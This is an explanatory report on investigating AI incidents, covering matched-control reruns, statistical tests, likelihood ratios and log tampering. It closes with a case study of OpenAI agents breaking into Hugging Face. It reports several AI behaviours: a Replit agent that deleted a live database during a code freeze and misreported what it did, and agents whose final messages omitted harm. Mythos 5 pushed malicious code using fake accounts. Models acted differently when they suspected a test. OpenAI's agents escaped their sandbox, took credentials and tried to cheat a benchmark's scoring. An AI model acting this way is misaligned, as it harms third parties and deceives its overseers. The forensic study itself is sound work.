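A single run with the suspected cause and a single run without it prove little, because a model can act differently each time it gets the same input. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment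 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. At a rate of 9 in 43, an investigator who repeated the exercise once would have about a 79% chance of seeing no such actions, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing them at least once.

The incident is also only one run. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack. Someone with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

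### Building a matched control

The method in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, published in November 2026, is called ROGUE-AI. The researchers run an agent several times in two offline copies of each incident: the incident condition, which contains the suspected cause, H, and the matched control, which doesn't. They then estimate

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm. If the agent does harm in 40% of runs with H and 5% without it, τ is 35 percentage points. The "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes H, instead of comparing cases where it happened to be present or absent. Invoices with hidden text may also come from unfamiliar suppliers or ask for larger sums, and either of those could change what the assistant does.

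The method has five validity conditions:

- The harm must be possible when H is present. The researchers check this with a script that acts recklessly, and with a model that they have told to act recklessly.
- The harm must be impossible without H, so the same reckless runs have to end harmlessly in the control.
- The two copies must differ only in H. For prompt injection, the control has neutral text of the same length in the same place.
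- An agent doing the task normally must come across H, without any inducement stronger than the report describes.
- The copy must be faithful to the report. Neutral defaults fill any gaps, and the builder may not add a rule, pressure or a hint.

If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of τ for the rebuilt incident. The last two conditions determine whether the result also applies to the real incident. In the invoice case, the second condition would be too strict, because the assistant might pay a false bill by mistake even without a hidden line, and the control would measure how often that happens.

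A program decides whether harm occurred by checking the files, database rows, payments and sent mail after each run. It doesn't use the agent's own account of what happened, which can omit or deny the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message did so in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. The project was under a code freeze, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the reported cause was that it did its development work on the same database the live site used.

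In the ROGUE-AI version, a user asks an agent to repair a search function during a code freeze. The test and live versions share a database, as documented in a project file. Running the tests rebuilds one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database.

Across five current models, the agents wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead an agent to destroy live data without an attacker. It doesn't establish that Replit's agent deleted the data by running tests, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs and had to choose a plausible way it could have happened.

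The result also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped them in one of three runs with the researchers' own agent software, but in none of three with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, where it stopped to ask for permission. An investigator should rerun an incident with the original model and agent software whenever possible, because the average across five other models may be a poor guide to the one that did the harm.

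### How many runs are enough

Suppose the investigator gives the assistant the forged invoice 15 times, and it makes the payment in 7 of them. With neutral text in place of the hidden line, it makes no payment in 15 runs. If the line had no effect, the seven payments could have fallen anywhere among the 30 runs. The probability that all seven would fall in the first group by chance is

p = C(15, 7) / C(30, 7) = 6,435 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.003

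This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which ROGUE-AI also uses. Other results would be much less convincing:

| Payments with the hidden line | Payments without it | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 |
| 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.003 |
| 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the assistant pays fairly often without the hidden line, so the investigator can't tell whether the line made any difference.

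Even the third row doesn't prove that the assistant would never pay without the line. With no payments in n runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 15 runs this limit is about 20%, so the assistant might still pay a false bill like this one up to a fifth of the time. Getting the limit below 5% would take 73 runs without a payment, and below 1% would take 381.

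An investigator who tests many suspected causes also has to allow for chance results. About one in 20 harmless passages would be expected to reach p = 0.05 by chance. ROGUE-AI corrects its p-values for this. The passage-attribution methods described earlier can reduce the number of suspected causes before any reruns begin.

### Results from 108 replications

The researchers collected 253 reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. Another two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. In one case, journalists had blamed an AI agent in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. An investigator who starts from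 press coverage could spend weeks testing a cause that played no part in the incident.

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each of the five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. In the main tests, 32 replications showed a statistically significant difference between incident and control runs, and another 23 showed some harm but too little to reach significance. Two had no control, and 51 showed no harm. The researchers later reproduced the harm in 39 of those 51, 23 of them by using older or weaker models and the rest by making changes such as restoring a missing detail or giving the agent more turns. They say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, which is a generous figure because one harmful run was enough to count.

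Each model ran only three times per condition, so the effects of some real causes probably didn't reach statistical significance. Still, the 32 are the better guide to how often a public report contains enough information for a convincing test.

Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The share without an attacker, 86%, may not hold for all AI incidents, because companies may never disclose some and journalists prefer striking ones. The researchers also left out harm from faults in a vendor's infrastructure and from agents with malicious owners. The classification relied on reports, in which a well-hidden attack may look like an ordinary mistake. For 66 of the 72 incidents, labels from another model that hadn't seen the original ones matched them on whether there was an attacker.

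### Using controls to separate an attack from an internal cause

In a real investigation there are usually several suspects, and each needs its own control. For the €40,000 payment, the investigator could make these changes one at a time:

| Change | If the payments stop | If they continue at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hidden line with neutral text | The line contributed, which points to prompt injection | The line was unnecessary |
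| Restore the approved weights | A change to the weights contributed, through tampering or a bad update | The cause was already in the approved weights, or lies elsewhere |
| Restore last month's system prompt and settings | A change to them contributed, whoever made it | The change was unnecessary |
| Use the approved weights, prompt and settings with clean invoices | The payments needed something that the investigator removed | The system does the harm as approved, so the cause is probably internal |

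The last test is the most important for an internal cause. It can't rule out poisoning that happened before the company approved the model, so the investigator still needs the searches described in the previous section.

Restoring the old weights can show that the new ones mattered, but the investigator still needs the provenance records to find out who changed them.

As with passages in a context window, two causes can hide each other or work only together. If the investigator suspects both the forged invoice and a false policy in the retrieval store, rerunning the incident with both, with each one alone, and with neither would reveal either pattern. The problem seems to be common. ROGUE-AI looked for the causes of 208 harmful runs and found multiple causes in 62.

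To test the hidden line fairly, the investigator also has to restart the run from before the assistant read the invoice. If the software saved the full context window, starting just before the payment is easier because nothing has to be reconstructed. But by then the assistant may already have written in its notes, after reading the hidden line, that the supplier was "pre-approved". Deleting the line at that point would leave the note in place, and the assistant might pay anyway.

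### Positive tests for an internal cause

Ruling out attacks one by one supports an internal cause only by elimination. The case is stronger if investigators also identify what in the task or the model produced the harm. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading the reasoning trace for possible explanations, then testing them by changing the environment. The researchers practised on six set-ups in which agents behaved in concerning ways. Because nobody knows for certain why a model acted, they look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

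This caution is reasonable because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes, researchers who have looked closely at concerning behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it.

To find such reasons, ROGUE-AI returned to the first harmful step in each of the 208 runs and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the original context and again after each of several small edits. It counted an edit as revealing a cause if the edit at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length didn't. The neutral note was needed to tell whether the content of an edit mattered or whether any extra text would have changed the model's choice.

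In 63 runs, the user's task had asked for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent to take it. In 53, the agent had never seen the hazard, and a warning would have helped. Only 13 runs depended on an attacker's text. In another 42, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, not even a warning just before the model acted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of those 42 runs.

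Adding a warning to the rerun can help separate malfunction from misbehaviour. If the assistant stops paying when told that the supplier is fictitious and the money will be lost, it probably made the original payment because it had missed the danger. If it pays anyway, ignorance is a poor explanation. This is evidence of misbehaviour but not proof, because the assistant may not have understood the warning.

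Anthropic ran similar tests on the models in its cybersecurity incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In the Mythos 5 case, the researchers showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The model could apparently recognise the evidence, so inability is a weak explanation for what happened. The result supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased.

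### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

These tests can identify what drives a model's behaviour in one situation, but not how it came to behave that way. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

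The investigators would first establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for the root cause, for instance by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would also check whether the developer's planned repair addresses that cause.

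METR says this would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the resulting model differs. An ablation test is a matched control for training. If a model trained without the 300 suspicious invoices no longer pays the supplier, the investigator has much better evidence than any search of the data could provide. Many companies can afford to retrain a small fine-tuned model, but retraining a leading model from scratch would be extremely expensive.

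A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's first investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion was far smaller. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and concentrated mostly on one week of events. Anthropic later agreed to something closer to the proposal for four incidents of its own, giving METR eight weeks, an option to extend, and access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

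Anthropic looked for a single root cause but didn't find one. It found examples of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training runs, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training hadn't directly rewarded such reasoning.

### When a rerun misleads

If the provider has retired the model, or now serves another one under the same name, a rerun tests the wrong system. This can be a serious problem, because 23 replications worked only with older or weaker models. In one reported incident, an agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five current models repeated the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B did. An investigator with only a current model might have dismissed a real cause.

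Missing logs cause a similar problem. The researchers never reproduced the incident in 12 of the 108 replications, seven of which involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The reports described the harmful command but not the conversation and tool results that led to it. Guessing the missing details can change the outcome. A second AI system rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. For only six of the 11, the two versions agreed on whether the incident happened again.

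Safety software can also interfere with these reruns. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in the incident condition of 30 replications. Those runs were harmless, but they don't show what the model would have done without the filter.

The hardest problem is that the model may suspect a test. It might then behave more carefully than usual, or take more risks because it assumes that no real person can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models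 behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

A model's claim to be in a simulation doesn't make the harm irrelevant, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran UK AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

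More realistic reruns would reduce the uncertainty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. A matched control also helps. Both conditions are equally artificial, so much of the effect of that artificiality should cancel out, unless the suspected cause itself reveals the test to the model. In the replication of EchoLeak, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the planted requests attacks and refused them. A comparison with neutral text would then show no harm in either condition, even if the same instruction had succeeded against the original assistant.

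## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

The company with the €40,000 payment may now have a suspicious invoice, a hash that doesn't match and a set of reruns, and this evidence may point to different causes. The table shows how five common findings bear on the main causes, assuming the logs are genuine and complete.

| Finding | Stolen credential | Prompt injection | Altered weights, settings or software | Poisoned training data | Internal cause |
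|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used an unknown credential, and the model made no matching tool call | Favours | Nearly excludes | Leaves open | Nearly excludes | Nearly excludes |
| The deployed weights don't match the approved hash | Leaves open | Leaves open | Favours | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| The context window contains planted text | Leaves open | Favours | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
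| The model orders the payment just as often on clean inputs | Leaves open | Nearly excludes | Favours | Favours | Favours |
| The model makes the same error in unrelated sessions | Leaves open | Nearly excludes, unless the sessions share a document | Favours | Favours | Favours |

No finding in the table points only to an internal cause. A model that misbehaves on clean inputs may have learned the behaviour in ordinary training, or someone may have edited its settings, as happened with Grok's system prompt in May 2025.

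The table treats the causes as alternatives, but an attack and a fault can combine, as with the forged invoice and the missing check. The investigator can avoid this problem by asking whether the assistant would have made the payment without the planted text, because the answer can only be yes or no.

### The likelihood ratio

"Favours" can mean anything from a slight hint to near-proof. Forensic scientists measure the difference with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two rival explanations:

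likelihood ratio = P(finding | explanation A) / P(finding | explanation B)

Suppose a search flags a passage in 90% of cases with a real injection and in 5% of cases without one. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. On the scale in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, a ratio in the tens means that the hit is "more probable" if there was an injection than if there wasn't. A ratio in the hundreds makes it "much more probable", and one below about 3 doesn't help to distinguish the two explanations. The Regulator doubts that a single observation would reach 1,000 without a large, relevant dataset. AI forensics has few such datasets, so a report that claims a ratio in the thousands deserves suspicion.

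The likelihood ratio depends heavily on which alternative explanation the investigator chooses. If the investigator compares an injection with "the assistant paid for no reason", almost any odd text in the invoice will look like strong evidence of an attack. A fairer alternative is "the assistant mistook a quotation for a bill". Both explanations may also be wrong. ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European network of forensic institutes, points out that a likelihood ratio gives no information about explanations outside the pair. If an employee ordered the payment and now denies it, a careful comparison of injection with error could still lead the company to the wrong conclusion.

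The investigator should estimate the probabilities before seeing the result, because it is easy to believe afterwards that one expected it. If the investigator already knows the result, ENFSI suggests asking a colleague who hasn't seen it to make the estimates.

### A worked example

Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that an injection caused the payment. After a hit, multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%.

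The investigator then removes the flagged passage and reruns the assistant, which pays just as often. If the injection was the cause, this result might occur 5% of the time, for instance if the assistant had already copied the instruction into its notes. Otherwise it might occur 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18, which exactly cancels the ratio of 18 from the hit.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of injection |
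|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| The search flags a passage | 18 | 82% |
| The search flags a passage, but removing it changes nothing | 18 × 1/18 = 1 | 20% |
| The search finds nothing, and the context was certainly kept | 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11 | 2.6% |
| The search finds nothing, and there was a 40% chance that the context was kept | 0.64 / 0.98 ≈ 0.65 | 14% |

In the last row, a search cannot find an injection if the context is gone. The probability of finding nothing is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64 if there was an injection, and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.98 if there was not.

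The inputs in this example are invented, but some of them resemble published results. When Wang and colleagues gave a detector only the three most influential passages, its error rates implied a likelihood ratio between roughly 13 and 17, but a hit on a long document given whole would have provided no evidence. An investigator should therefore check how much the answer changes when the inputs do. With a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the hit would raise the probability only to 53%.

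The starting figure matters just as much. ROGUE-AI classified 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which two were prompt injections. At that rate, the same hit would give a 34% probability of an injection. It is therefore a mistake to read a ratio of 18 as meaning that an injection is 18 times as likely as an error. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Forensic Science Regulator wants experts to warn against it in their reports. An expert witness normally gives the ratio and leaves the overall probability to the court, which has heard the other evidence. A company deciding what to repair has to estimate that probability itself.

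Multiplying ratios is safe only when the findings are independent, given each explanation. PromptLocate is built on the detector DataSentinel, so if both flag the same sentence, the second hit adds little evidence. Counting the two hits separately would give a ratio of 18 × 18 = 324 and a probability of almost 99%. P-values don't belong in this multiplication either, because ENFSI accepts significance tests for describing results but not for measuring their strength as evidence. This would include the Fisher's test used on the reruns.

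### What a failed search is worth

Thompson and Scurich (2018) warn in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead forensic scientists, because failing to find a trace after looking for it can be informative. In the example, finding no trace cut the probability of an injection from 20% to 2.6%.

How informative a missing trace is depends on whether the trace would have survived. *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) discusses a man accused of attacking a woman who had spat on his T-shirt. If the laboratory finds none of her DNA on the shirt, the result supports his denial, but if he changed shirts straight after the alleged attack, it doesn't help either side. Likewise, finding no trace of an attack on an AI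 system doesn't help either side if the trace would have been in a context window that nobody saved.

A failed search is also neutral when both explanations make it equally likely. In another of their cases, everyone agrees that somebody spat on a woman, but the accused man denies it was him. Finding no foreign DNA on her clothes doesn't help, since a different attacker would have been just as likely to leave none. Similarly, if everyone agrees that a thief used the assistant's login, the lack of a recorded address doesn't help show which of two suspects it was, unless one of them was better at hiding the address.

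A successful search doesn't have this weakness. If there was only a 40% chance that the context survived, both probabilities in the ratio for a hit shrink by the same factor, and the ratio is still 18. Poor logging makes investigators less likely to find the planted sentence, but if they do find it, and it was in the context window, it is as good as evidence from a complete archive. They can then test its effect directly by removing it.

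An internal cause is harder to prove because investigators often have to infer it from several searches that found no attack. Suppose an internal cause has a starting probability of 60%, and each of four kinds of attack has 10%. The investigator searches for each kind, with the error rates above, and finds nothing. If the records are complete, the probability of an internal cause rises to about 93%. If each search has only a 40% chance of having the records it needs, the probability rises to only about 70%. A company with poor logs could therefore search for every kind of attack, find nothing, and learn little.

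If no practical search can detect a backdoor, a failed search for it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even with perfect records. Direct tests for an internal cause are therefore worth running even after every search for an attack has failed. One such test is to warn the model about the danger and see whether it goes ahead.

The reason a record is missing can be evidence. A log that expired after 30 days would be gone whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If ten minutes around the payment are missing from an otherwise complete log, somebody may have deleted them, although the investigator should check whether a crash caused the gap.

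### False traces and interested parties

The example so far assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the investigator. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite assumption, that "the record is produced by the suspects". The agents, their operator and any intruder may all have been able to influence the logs.

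A thief with a stolen login could leave a forged invoice in the mailbox so that the company blames its AI assistant. The invoice would look like strong evidence of a prompt injection until someone checked whether it had been in the model's input. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) shows that planted text can also mislead the AI tools investigators use.

Honest companies have preferences as well. An operator may prefer to report a hack, because that sounds better than admitting it let an assistant pay bills without supervision. The vendor may prefer to blame the customer's configuration. Suppose a vendor would blame the customer in 95% of cases where the customer was at fault and in 80% of cases where the customer wasn't. Its statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the investigator can largely ignore it. A statement that hurts the party making it is more informative.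 Anthropic's later conclusion that its own model had reasoned recklessly deserves more weight than its first explanation, which put most of the blame on the test set-up.

An interested party can also mislead without lying. A vendor with 400 relevant transcripts might hand over only the 20 that make its product look best. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that a partial set of material can be a biased sample, and expects an expert who was refused access to explain how that limits their conclusion.

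Some evidence is much harder for an interested party to forge:

- **Records that somebody else holds.** An operator that invents a forged invoice after the event can put it in its own mailbox, but can't easily add it to the email provider's delivery log.
- **Hashes sent outside before the dispute began.** These expose later edits, as described earlier.
- **The provider's token count.** If the operator inserts a planted sentence into a saved context window, the window will be longer than the one the provider charged for, unless the operator removes some other text.
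- **Fingerprints made while the model ran.** A TOPLOC fingerprint held by an outsider could expose a sentence added to the transcript later.
- **Reruns that the other side can repeat.** If both parties have the weights, inputs and settings, neither has to trust the other's result.

Specialised logging software can also help detect tampering. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports testing a system called Nitro against two log-tampering attacks, 20 times each. Nitro detected the changes every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact. Like a hash chain, it does not protect against entries that were false or missing from the start.

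Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering every entry in each channel, such as tool calls or memory writes, so that a missing number would reveal a missing entry. A component outside the agents' control would do the recording, but whoever controls that component could still leave entries out before numbering them. The researchers conclude that no single organisation's records can solve this problem, and that the best available check is to compare them with another organisation's.

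They also worry about groups of agents that spread a harmful act among themselves, which they call attribution laundering. Suppose any one of three assistants could have approved the payment. If the investigator removes one, another approves it, so three separate reruns would suggest that none of them mattered. The proposed remedy is to compare these results with a rerun that removes all three:

ρ = (effect of removing all − sum of the effects of removing each) / effect of removing all

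Here removing all three prevents the payment and removing any one has no effect, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. A value near 1 shows that the harm came from the group, but not that anyone intended this, because companies often install interchangeable agents so that work can continue when one fails. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real cases.

### Wording the finding

Sardianos and colleagues would limit what an investigator may claim according to the evidence:

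| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A plausible account pieced together from the logs | A hypothesis |
| A sealed log, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the system recorded |
| The sealed log, plus reruns without the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
| All of this, confirmed by independent records from another organisation | Which person or organisation was behind it |

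HANSARD is only a design, and one of its rules seems too strict. Under that rule, a company that hadn't sealed its logs before the incident could offer only a hypothesis, even if an outside mail server had its own copy of the forged invoice. The requirement for outside confirmation before naming anyone is more convincing, since a false accusation can do serious damage and a suspect's server may itself have been hacked.

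Claims in one report can differ greatly in strength, and a single grade for the whole report would hide those differences. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant, the advisory firm combines its own findings with the provider's in one report and grades each claim separately.

A report also shouldn't let readers mistake strong evidence on an easy question for strong evidence on the one that matters. A hash mismatch can prove almost beyond doubt that the file isn't the approved one, but a hurried reader may take this as equally strong proof that somebody attacked the company. ENFSI warns about the same mistake with DNA, where a near-certain match can look like proof of the alleged assault even though innocent contact would have left the same DNA.

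The Forensic Science Regulator lists phrases to avoid when the expert has only one side's explanation. One such phrase would be "the findings are consistent with an attack", because they may be equally consistent with an error. The statement "there was no planted text" is an inference from the fact that investigators found none. Experts should also leave legal concepts such as dishonesty and recklessness to the court. An AI investigator can report that somebody added a payment instruction in white type, but the court decides whether that person committed fraud.

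For the worked example, a suitable finding might read:

> We searched the complete context window and found a hidden sentence in one invoice. We would be 10 to 100 times as likely to find this if a planted instruction caused the payment as if the assistant had mistaken a quotation for a bill. When we removed the sentence and reran the assistant, it paid just as often. That result favours the mistake about as strongly, so together the two results favour neither explanation. We had the operator's logs and the model's weights, but not its original training data. We have not tested for poisoning or checked whether an employee ordered the payment. Our error rates come from published tests on other systems, and we would revise this finding if we had better data.

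The range replaces the exact figure of 18 because the Forensic Science Regulator recommends giving only the order of magnitude when the data are limited. An expert who relies on experience alone should say so and add that another expert might disagree.

### What courts and regulators ask for

In England and Wales, a criminal court can admit an expert's opinion if it is relevant, goes beyond what the court would know, comes from a competent witness and is reliable enough. The Forensic Science Regulator also expects methods to be validated and experts to be tested regularly on cases with known answers, ideally without their knowing it. AI forensics is well short of this, and no investigator can yet quote an error rate from a large set of realistic cases. The exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden goal was a step towards such testing.

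The EU's AI Act requires less certainty about the cause from a company reporting a serious incident than a court would probably require from an expert. According to Sardianos and colleagues, a company must report once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, while admissibility in court remains a matter for each country's law. A proposed AI liability directive would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant rebutted it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. People harmed by an AI system therefore can't rely on that presumption when the evidence they need is on someone else's servers.

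The US federal judiciary has drafted two rules that would matter to these investigations. Draft Rule 707 would apply when a party presents AI output without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). It could well cover the output of a program that ranked the invoice as the likely cause. The party would have to show that the program used sufficient data and reliable methods, and that it applied those methods reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, although good validation studies might be enough in exceptional circumstances.

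Under the committee's draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators can access the system. A company that tested its assistant with a closed model that the provider later retired would struggle on most of these points.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. This includes text as well as pictures and sound, so the rule could apply to an invented transcript or log. A party challenging a transcript would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the transcript would then have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules sees no need for this rule yet. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported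 having dealt with a possible deepfake.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent both Rule 707 and the deepfake question back for further study in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. For now, an expert who uses AI tools to investigate an AI incident has to satisfy Rule 702, the ordinary federal rule on expert testimony. A party that offers a saved transcript has an easier task, because it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the transcript genuine.

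## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an apparent attacker that was another company's AI

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's production systems, taking credentials and reading internal datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire intrusion. The company could describe the agents' actions in detail, but it didn't know which model they used or who was running them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

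On 20 July, OpenAI, which had been investigating what looked like a separate problem, revealed that the intruders were its own models. Without being told to, they had escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and gone to Hugging Face for clues about how to cheat on the test.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

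Some of the best evidence came from the machine the agents had worked from, which belonged to a customer of another cloud company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later summary, which says the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while shutting them out, and matched these with the logs of its own platform. If somebody had reset the machine first, Hugging Face would have had to rely mostly on its own logs. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

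Even this unusually good log left most of the attribution open:

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do? | About 17,600 actions, in order | The preparations inside OpenAI |
| How many agents took part? | A "swarm", of unknown size | About 700 |
| Which model did they use? | Unknown | Mostly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
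| Who was running them? | Unknown | OpenAI, as part of a test |
| What did they want? | Probably the test's solutions (an inference made after 20 July) | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

None of the identification tests described earlier would have helped much with the third question, because nobody outside OpenAI had the research model to compare against.

The last row shows the limits of inferring motive from actions. The agents opened only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning traces and found that many agents already believed their tasks had no solution and were more interested in how to fool the scoring program.

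In its July disclosure, Hugging Face considered that the model might be a hosted one that somebody had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight one without restrictions. Either would normally mean that a person wanted to break in. The company also noticed that the agents' software seemed to be built on a tool for security research. That observation was close to the truth, but a criminal could also use such a tool.

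### How two companies' records matched

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its internal research systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes what followed. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and discovered that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about revoking the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls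 this his favourite detail of the case.

Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear when Hugging Face first saw the server's name or whether it recognised the name.

Each match had another possible explanation:

| Match | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Two credentials | Some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated thief could have found them |
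| The storage account | Its login was also publicly exposed |
| The server name | An intruder could have copied it from OpenAI, or planted it to mislead |

The three matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the companies were almost certainly investigating the same incident. But an outside hacker who had broken into both companies could have left the same matches. To rule that out, OpenAI needed its own records linking the storage account to particular test runs, and transcripts of what the agents in those runs had done.

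The match was still the decisive step in the attribution, because without it neither company had a reason to look at the other's evidence. It also depended on OpenAI's responders keeping copies of the public files they wanted taken down. Without those copies, they might not have found the credentials.

### An attack for one company and misbehaviour for the other

For Hugging Face, this was an attack by any ordinary standard. An intruder had used other people's credentials, run commands on the company's servers and copied private code. Hugging Face had to fix the vulnerabilities and replace the passwords whether or not a person had intended the harm.

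For OpenAI, the cause was its own models doing something it didn't want, not an outside attacker. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as its review continues, that it initially understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

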